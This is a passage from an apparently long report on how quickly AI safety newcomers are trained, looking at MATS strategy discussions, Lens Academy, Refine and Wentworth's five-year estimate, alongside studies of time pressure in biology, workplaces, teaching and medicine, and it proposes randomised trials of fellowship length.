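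A fellow who spends one week of a ten-week placement on strategy loses a tenth of the research time. The week is worthwhile if it makes the other nine at least 11% more valuable. That is easy to achieve when choosing between projects of very different value, but impossible if a mentor has already chosen the project, unless the week improves how the fellow carries it out or what they do next. The student would therefore do better to think about strategy before she applies, when she can still choose the mentor.

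### MATS's discussion groups

MATS tried to make time for strategy during its winter 2023–24 programme. Its reviewers had found that the previous summer's fellows were much better at planning their research than at explaining how it would reduce risk. For *MATS AI Safety Strategy Curriculum*, Ronny Fernandez wrote most of the reading lists and questions for seven weekly discussions, each lasting an hour to an hour and a half. The topics were:

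1. how AGI might arise
2. whether the world is vulnerable to AI
3. how hard alignment is
4. how to prioritise research
5. what AI companies were doing
6. which government measures would help
7. what a good future might look like

The fourth week included Kidd's exercise on choosing a plan under uncertain timelines. Some questions also had a deadline. For one, groups had ten minutes to define the next safety level in Anthropic's policy and were told to imagine that everyone would adopt their answer.

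All 63 fellows were in discussion groups by default but could opt out. The median fellow attended four of the seven discussions and thought they contributed a small part of the programme's value. About 51% would have preferred fewer discussions, and another 5.7% many fewer. One fellow estimated that the discussions took about half a day a week, including the reading. At that rate, all seven would take three and a half of the programme's 50 working days, or 7%.

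The Lens co-founder had heard that MATS fellows responded that they were there now and wanted to do the empirical research they had come for. The survey gives this second-hand report some support, but it also suggests other reasons for the poor reception. Some fellows found the material too basic, and many wanted better facilitators. The fellow who mentioned the half-days wanted more of the sessions at the start, before deadlines approached. About 43% of respondents didn't ask for fewer discussions.

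MATS made the groups optional for the next programme. *MATS AI Safety Strategy Curriculum v2*, mostly by Daniel Filan, describes the summer 2024 version. It had five weeks and a short list of core readings, because many fellows hadn't had time for everything. The organisers estimated that the core readings for the last four weeks took about two hours and forty minutes in total, but later admitted that one text they had put at 45 minutes had probably taken most people longer. The new version dropped the week on how to prioritise research, the subject closest to the newcomers' complaint.

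MATS had more success when it rewarded strategic thinking. In the winter programme, every fellow had to submit a research plan halfway through, and the theory of change counted for 40 of the 100 marks. Many reused parts of the plan in grant applications, and the main fund they applied to accepted 30 of 42. The median mark for the theory of change was 32 out of 40, the same as for planned activities, so the gap that had worried MATS the previous summer was no longer visible. MATS thought the discussion groups might have helped, but it had also run workshops on the subject, and the marking may have changed between programmes.

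Fellows' self-ratings were less encouraging. On a ten-point scale, they thought their theories of change had improved by 1.25 points on average, less than their knowledge of the field (1.93), technical skills (1.53) or research taste (1.35). Several said they were also helped by research managers, who met fellows regularly to discuss their projects. One fellow said a manager had encouraged them to think about the purpose of their research, and another valued having somewhere to question their project's direction. These regular meetings may be easier to keep up than a reading group, because they also help with the work due that week.

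MATS's *Autumn 2026* lists "Strategy & Forecasting" as a separate track for applicants, alongside empirical research, theory, policy and others. This fits the argument that not everyone has to be a strategist. It may also give fellows on the empirical track even less reason to think about strategy, unless they talk with fellows on the strategy track.

### A strategy course in five days

Lens Academy was founded to give newcomers a deeper understanding of the danger from superintelligence. Its founders write in *We started Lens Academy* that most introductory courses cover many topics, and that people often finish them unable to explain why alignment is hard or to think strategically about what to work on. In August 2026 the academy opened Forecasting, Modeling, and Shaping AI Futures, a free online course it adapted from a Redwood Research reading list. Participants practise forecasting when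 powerful AI will arrive and how quickly it will improve, analyse how it might take over, and compare strategies for preventing a takeover.

The course takes six weeks at about five hours a week, or participants can take it as a five-day intensive. If both versions cover the same 30 hours, the intensive requires six hours of study a day. Someone with a full-time job may concentrate better during a week off than on evenings after work. But participants in the intensive have only a night between one day's arguments and the next, and the newcomers complained that people don't give their ideas enough time. As with BlueDot's course, though, the choice of formats may only be a convenience for people with jobs.

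Lens's advertising appeals to the incentives that its co-founder criticises. In its announcement, Lens promised strategic reasoning "that impresses hiring managers" and told readers that enrolment closed that day or soon after. Such advertising may be the only practical way to get busy people to study a subject that does little for a CV. The course had no application process, and Lens warned that it would have rough edges. Lens has published no results yet, and even a good completion rate wouldn't show whether participants went on to choose better work.

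Lens's introductory course follows a single book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a comment on a participant's review, *Reflections on Lens Academy AI Risk Fundamentals*, the founder called the book imperfect but relatively compelling, and expected to add other material. Reading one long argument takes more patience than sampling dozens of articles, though participants who read only one side may end up deferring to the book's authors.

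### Programmes for conceptual research

Conceptual research tries to work out what the alignment problem is and which kinds of solution could work, often before there is anything to test. *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*, from the London AI company Conjecture, explains that newcomers get almost no feedback from online forums, and that most useful criticism comes from other researchers, whom a beginner usually doesn't know. In 2022, Conjecture set up an incubator called Refine to help newcomers develop their own research agendas.

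Refine lasted about three months. Participants spent the first week on readings, discussions and exercises about how people come to know things, and then had a "blog post day". *Refine*, an index of the programme's posts, lists a second such day in August and a third in September. Even a programme for original thinking therefore had participants write publicly almost immediately. But a blog post is a smaller commitment than a paper, and it was one way to get the criticism participants lacked.

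Conjecture ran only one cohort of Refine. In *What I Learned Running Refine*, published that November, Adam Shimi, who ran the programme, explained that aiming properly at its goal would have taken more effort than he had given it, and that MATS was already doing well at expanding conceptual research. One outside review concluded that Refine had failed to achieve its goals. But someone who had discussed the programme with Shimi thought it harsh to judge it only by whether participants found completely new directions, since few would do so even if everything went well. The same person thought Refine had clearly been too short, but added that a much longer programme would demand a lot of whoever ran it.

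*AFFINE*, a retrospective from 2026, describes a shorter version of the same idea, an intensive retreat where participants taught one another about the deepest difficulties of alignment and could talk individually with mentors. The organisers wrote it as a story to convey the spirit of the event, a month after the retreat ended, which was too soon to know whether anyone's research had improved. If Refine's three months were too few to produce new directions, a retreat can at best help people start looking for one.

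### Five years of bad ideas

The best-known estimate of how long it takes to become useful in this kind of research comes from *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (johnswentworth, 2022). Wentworth guessed that most newcomers need about five years to get from their first bad idea to "something plausibly useful". He had very limited data and called his impressions subjective. Others have repeated the figure as a reason to treat alignment research as a career, and one reader responded to such a claim by asking how anyone could know the figure without testing it.

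Wentworth didn't think newcomers had to wait five years. In summer 2022 he trained about a dozen people through MATS, and he guessed that the training saved the median participant about three years. Participants looked for faults in their own and one another's plans, and he encouraged them to change direction, which most did several times. They also spent two days learning to predict his objections and a third day learning to predict Eliezer Yudkowsky's.

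This makes a large difference on short timelines. If AGI is three years away, someone on the five-year path won't become useful in time, while someone who needs only two more years after the training will have most of a year left. If it is ten years away, the first person will have five useful years and the second nearly eight. Wentworth expected people to progress more slowly if they focused on the details of one approach, so simply spending longer in a job or a doctorate would help less than regular argument. However, he was judging his own teaching, based on whether his students' ideas looked more mature to him.

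Wentworth's readers disagreed about what counts as a bad idea. His main example was training an AI to help align other AIs, which he thought about 75% of newcomers from machine learning suggested first. Evan Hubinger, now Anthropic's alignment science lead, replied that such ideas were reasonable directions, but were whole research topics and not yet solutions. Two years later, the MATS strategy course included an argument for AI-assisted feedback among its core readings. Radford Neal objected that if an experienced researcher rejects every early idea, a newcomer may never notice that one of the rejections was mistaken. Wentworth answered that he gave little direct feedback for this reason and preferred groups of peers.

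Some people have done useful work in much less than five years, as Collin Burns did with a paper in the second year of his doctorate. One MATS mentor said the biggest result of mentoring an earlier group of fellows was research on steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity. *Applying to MATS* reports that fellows have co-authored more than 160 papers, with over 7,800 citations, since late 2021. If everyone needed five years after joining such a programme to contribute, even the first fellows would only now be starting to do so.

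Wentworth could reply that many of those papers are about easy problems, and citations can't show whether he's right. The length of someone's preparation also depends on when the count begins. Hobbhahn joined MATS about a year after starting safety research on the side, but more than seven years after receiving his copy of *Superintelligence*. Many other fellows arrived with years of experience in mathematics or programming. Wentworth had spent about five years on related problems and thought this saved him only three or four years on alignment, so he didn't recommend it as a shortcut.

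The estimate and the early successes are easier to reconcile if they concern different abilities. Wentworth estimated how long people take to find a worthwhile direction of their own. Many of the quick successes came from people working with a mentor who already had one. In the winter programme, mentors most often shaped their fellows' projects, and some assigned the topic. A beginner can therefore become useful within months by relying on somebody else's judgement, the deference that the newcomers on LessWrong complained about. This works well as long as the mentor is right and employers need people to carry out others' ideas.

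### Who writes these accounts

Personal accounts are good evidence of how haste affects people but poor evidence of how often it does. Only the person involved can report that they chose a project without thinking, or couldn't enjoy a weekend. But LessWrong attracts people who care about reasoning carefully, so its readers are probably more likely than other researchers to notice and regret a hurried decision. Researchers who are happily running experiments have less reason to write about their experience, and people who gave up after a month may no longer read the forum.

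Several of the people quoted here run projects that would benefit if readers agreed with them. The Lens co-founder offers a strategy course, the PauseAI leader needs patient volunteers, and MATS publishes its fellows' citation counts to attract applicants. They may have started these projects because they believed what they say, but readers hear less from people who saw the same problem and had no project to promote.

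The writers also can't know how they would have done had they moved faster or slower. A researcher who rushed into a fellowship and regrets it might have spent the extra months confused and demotivated, like the one who tried to settle the strategy first. Someone who thinks a year of reading was worthwhile doesn't know what they would have learned from a year of experiments.

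## Experiments and field studies on time pressure in other occupations

Nobody has run a controlled study of hurried preparation in AI safety. Evidence from laboratories, offices, schools and hospitals can help test whether rushing lowers the quality of work, whether deadlines narrow people's thinking, and whether short training produces weaker practitioners.

### Races between biologists

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) tested whether scientists do worse work when they fear that a rival will publish first. They studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores each structure on how well it fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein used these scores because they measure how well a team did the work, regardless of the protein's importance. Few other fields have a similar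 measure.

They first estimated how attractive each protein would have looked to a researcher choosing a project, by predicting how often other scientists would cite its structure. They based the predictions on facts known beforehand, such as the species the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it. They then compared attractive proteins (the 90th percentile) with unattractive ones (the 10th) among 16,215 structures from ordinary university and company laboratories. The chance that two teams were racing rose from about 6% for unattractive proteins to 10% for attractive ones. Laboratories finished the attractive structures about two and a half months sooner, and at a quality 0.7 standard deviations lower. At that gap, a typical attractive structure would score worse than about three-quarters of the unattractive ones.

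The difficulty of working on attractive proteins seems to explain little of the quality gap, since allowing for the proteins' size and complexity reduced it by only a tenth. When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, the quality gap was still about half a standard deviation, though the difference in speed was no longer statistically clear.

Hill and Stein's best check used another 4,219 structures from structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams that map large numbers of proteins. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of the structures they solve, so they have less to gain from winning a race. The quality of their structures also fell on attractive proteins, but by less. Hill and Stein attribute the difference to competition, which by this estimate saved over four months and lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations. They consider the estimate conservative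 because the structural genomics groups may have raced a little too.

The groups with less reason to race were also much faster, taking about seven months on average from collecting data to depositing a structure, while ordinary laboratories took about twenty. They saved much of that time by rarely writing papers, and their proteins were somewhat simpler. Yet they did better work on the most attractive proteins. The quality of work may therefore depend more on what people leave out to save time than on how quickly they finish.

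Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which 309 structural biologists imagined that they had promising early results. The researchers told a randomly chosen group that a rival team was probably doing the same project, and told the others that this was unlikely. Those who expected a rival planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for the others. They planned only 3.4% less checking overall, though the drop was 5–10% for repeating the main experiments and running extra ones. However, these were answers about an imaginary project, only about a tenth of the scientists contacted replied, and few people like to admit that they would cut corners. The same questions produced broadly similar results among 8,237 scientists from a wider range of fields.

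Other scientists later deposited better versions of many structures, which closed about three-quarters of the quality gap that Hill and Stein attributed to racing. However, they usually had to repeat the whole experiment, which typically cost $120,000. The total cost since 1971 comes to between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion.

Rushed work does less harm when other people can add to it. Hill and Stein give the example of a biologist who surveyed egg proteins from over 700 bird species. If he had rushed and surveyed only 350, someone else could have added the rest without repeating his work. Other researchers can likewise add questions to a safety benchmark that has too few. An experiment with a basic design error is more like a bad protein structure, because the work has to be repeated, though AI agents may make that easier.

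The biologists hurried partly because they overestimated the danger of losing a race. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), Hill and Stein found that teams that lost were only 2.6% less likely to publish. iSchools, an association of information-science schools, reports that the losers' work was nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top journal, and that 877 structural biologists greatly overestimated both the chance of losing and how much it would hurt them. AI safety researchers may also misjudge their deadline, but most people who made AI forecasts in the past two years expected too little progress.

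### Deadlines and new ideas

Critics of haste in AI safety worry that hurried people copy others and never ask whether something else would be more useful. A psychological theory called the attentional focus model predicts this. According to the model, people under time pressure concentrate on the task in front of them and drop anything that doesn't help finish it.

On average, though, people who feel more time pressure at work are about as innovative as anyone else. *The effect of time pressure on individual work outcomes* (Yuan, Wu and Xie, 2024) combined 44 samples with 14,694 people and found a correlation of 0.03 between time pressure and innovation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. *The nonlinear effect of time pressure on innovation performance* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2023) combined 50 samples and found a slightly positive correlation of 0.105, which was stronger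 in the samples that reported more pressure. A correlation of 0.105 would account for only about 1% of the differences in innovation between people.

These averages combine quite different situations. Yuan and colleagues found that more pressure went with slightly more innovation where people's work depended heavily on their teammates (0.13), and slightly less where they worked more independently (−0.10). Many AI safety fellows have their own project and a mentor, which is closer to independent work. The correlation was also 0.06 when people rated their own innovation and −0.06 when somebody else rated it, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

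The type of idea could also explain why the average is so close to zero. In *A New Perspective on Time Pressure and Creativity*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2023) collected data from 203 employees and their supervisors at several points in time, and separated radical ideas, which break with existing practice, from small improvements to it. Employees under more pressure spent less effort looking for knowledge outside their organisation, which was associated with fewer radical ideas. This pattern was weaker among people who planned far ahead. Small improvements were most common under moderate pressure, when employees were most likely to look for useful knowledge inside the organisation.

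This result fits the critics' complaint well. Someone in a hurry may keep improving a project but stop looking for a better one. The result also fits Transformer's report of eager interpretability trainees who reinvent methods from the academic literature. But Zhang and colleagues studied one fairly small group and didn't assign the deadlines, so people with tight deadlines may already have had jobs with less room for radical ideas.

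Whether pressure helps or harms may depend on supervision. Song and colleagues also surveyed 645 MBA students in China who had full-time jobs. High pressure was associated with more learning and innovation among those whose supervisors gave plenty of advice on how to improve, and with less of both among those who got little advice. The participants rated themselves, and the researchers chose them because they were easy to reach.

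If the same is true in AI safety, a ten-week deadline could help a fellow who has an attentive mentor and harm one who is mostly left alone. Programmes that expanded faster than they could find mentors would then make the same deadlines more harmful.

### Quickly trained teachers and doctors

Teach For America recruits graduates, trains them for a few weeks in the summer, and places them in schools in poor areas. Teachers usually qualify through a much longer course. If short training made people worse at teaching, their students should learn less.

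Clark, Chiang and colleagues (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Secondary Math Teachers from Teach For America*, ran the first large trial of secondary maths teachers from Teach For America and the Teaching Fellows programmes, which both put people into classrooms quickly. Students were randomly assigned to teachers, so the quickly trained teachers couldn't do well just by getting better students. Their students did as well as those of conventionally trained teachers, and in some cases better.

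The Teach For America recruits did best. *Supplying Disadvantaged Schools with Effective Teachers* (Chiang, Clark and McConnell, 2014) found that they raised maths achievement by more than other maths teachers in the same schools. Clark and colleagues found that Teaching Fellows did better than other novices and about as well as experienced teachers. The Teaching Fellows part of the trial covered 4,116 students, few of whom dropped out of the trial. The What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews education research for the US government, gave that part its highest rating in 2017.

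The trial shows that schools can safely hire these teachers, but it doesn't show that a few weeks of training is as good as a longer course. The researchers randomly assigned students to teachers but did not randomly assign teachers to short or long training. Clark and colleagues describe both programmes as highly selective. Their recruits might have been even better after a full course, and less able recruits might have struggled without one.

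Selection isn't a complete explanation either. US studies disagree on whether people with strong academic records make better teachers. A review of the trial, published by NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, quotes a description of this research as "very mixed".

New York University's medical school made a much smaller cut in training, letting students finish in three years instead of the usual four. In a study of its first seven years of three-year graduates, 136 of them scored about as well as 681 four-year graduates, both at medical school and early in their hospital training, according to NYU Langone, the university's medical centre. HealthDay's *Med School, Early Residency Outcomes Similar for Three-, Four-Year M.D. Grads* (2024) reports that in internal medicine, supervisors rated the three-year graduates higher than other first-year doctors.

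BlackDoctor's *Is 3 Years of Medical School Enough to Make Good Doctors?* reports that the three-year students did worse on one measure, their scores on the parts of the national licensing exam that students take during medical school. The researchers thought this was probably because the students had less time to study and already had a direct route into hospital training. By the end of their first year in hospital, they scored as well as the four-year graduates on the last part of the exam. The school was confident enough in the shorter course to open it to all its students in 2023.

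These results come from a single medical school, whose researchers were assessing its own programme, and the school didn't choose the three-year students at random. The shorter degree also reduces total training by less than it seems to, because every new doctor in the United States goes on to a residency, a period of supervised hospital work that usually lasts at least three years. A three-year graduate who does a three-year residency trains for six years instead of seven, a cut of one-seventh. A MATS fellow who skips a five-year doctorate cuts training time by about 96%, and may go straight to an employer with nobody free to supervise.

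### How far these results apply to AI safety

The teaching and medical results apply best to AI safety newcomers who carry out experiments that a mentor has designed. They are little help in estimating how long it takes to learn which experiments are worthwhile. A maths teacher has a set curriculum, and test results show within a year how much the students have learned. A doctor has textbooks, licensing exams and senior colleagues who know what good treatment looks like. In AI safety, people disagree about which problems matter, and a researcher could work on the wrong one for years while publishing well-regarded papers.

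The teachers are a better comparison than they first appear because they were carefully selected, as MATS fellows are. Because MATS is so selective, many of its fellows would probably do well after almost any sensible training. But the trial gives no reason to expect the same of someone with no technical background who takes a 25-hour course.

The biologists' work is closer to AI safety research, but they were racing for credit. If a team loses, the winner still provides the structure. If a safety researcher finishes too late, nobody else may have done the work, so speed has a benefit in AI safety that it mostly lacks in structural biology.

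The delay in Hill and Stein's experiment can show how large this benefit might be. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in any month if it hasn't arrived already, and a project is useful only if someone finishes it first. If there is a 50% chance of AGI within two years, taking 17 months instead of 11 makes the project 16% less likely to be finished in time, so the extra care would have to make the result about 19% more valuable to compensate. If there is a 50% chance within ten years, the delay makes the project only 3.4% less likely to be finished in time, and the result would have to be 3.5% more valuable. This calculation leaves out whatever the faster researcher does with the six months saved.

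A real deadline also makes mistakes harder to repair. Later teams produced the improved protein structures because they had time to redo the work, and safety researchers might not have that time. During the pandemic, AstraZeneca accidentally gave half doses to some volunteers in its COVID-19 vaccine trial, which made scientists less confident in the results. Hill and Stein cite this as a mistake that probably resulted from extreme time pressure. Correcting it would have meant starting again with new volunteers.

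Hill and Stein expect rushing to lower quality where each extra month of work improves the result, but not necessarily where quality depends on unpredictable breakthroughs. More checking usually improves an evaluation of an AI model, but a new idea about alignment might come in the first week or never. For research that depends on such ideas, the narrowing that Zhang and colleagues found would be a more serious worry than skipped checks.

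None of these studies changed people's beliefs about how long their field had left. The biologists worried about a rival over a period of months, the office workers felt busy, and the teachers and doctors had shorter courses. Someone who expects AGI in three years may face all these pressures at once, or none of them if they have a secure job and a patient manager.

### A test on fellowship applicants

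A large fellowship could test short training directly by taking applicants whom mentors consider good enough and randomly offering them either ten weeks or six months, with the same mentors and monthly pay. Applicants would have to agree in advance to accept either length. MATS has found that it can't reliably rank its best applicants, so a lottery among them would probably be about as fair as its usual choices.

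Later, senior researchers would score each person's best work without knowing which programme the person had attended. They might recognise some projects, so the organisers should remove names and dates and use several judges. They should also ask whether the person chose the problem, because a fellow on a ten-week programme might do excellent work on somebody else's idea.

The judging should happen at fixed times after the programme starts, such as one, two and four years. After one year, a fellow on a ten-week programme would have had 42 weeks for further work, and a fellow on a six-month programme only 26, so the time that longer training takes would count against it. The comparison should also include everyone who accepted a place, even those who left the field. Otherwise, a programme that drove out its weaker fellows would look better than it was.

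If MATS divided one round of 126 fellows equally between two groups, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, which is a larger effect than Hill and Stein attributed to competition. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, it would need about 784 fellows, or roughly two years of intake at three rounds a year. At MATS's rates for stipends and computing, the longer training would add about $3 million for one round and $19 million for the larger trial. Coefficient Giving's field-building team could afford either trial.

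Many fellows already continue into extensions, which would make the comparison less clear if people in the ten-week group found similar funding elsewhere. MATS could instead assign extensions by lottery whenever it has more suitable fellows than it can fund. A funder would also want a group of qualified applicants who got no place. Six months costs 2.6 times as much as ten weeks, so longer training is better value only if it adds more than 2.6 times as much to each person's work.

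Testing for haste requires a different experiment, because a six-month fellow can also be in a rush. A programme could keep everyone for ten weeks and randomly promise half of them three more months of pay, whatever they produced. If those fellows chose harder problems and checked their results more carefully than the rest, the pressure to earn the next position would be at least partly causing the haste. With 63 fellows in that half, the stipends would cost just under $1 million.

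The effect of beliefs about AGI would be the easiest to study. Researchers could copy Hill and Stein's survey and ask people in the field to plan a project, telling half to assume AGI will arrive in three years and half to assume fifteen. They could compare how long each group would spend, which checks they would skip, and whether they would choose a different problem. The survey would measure intentions rather than behaviour, but researchers could collect a few hundred replies within weeks.
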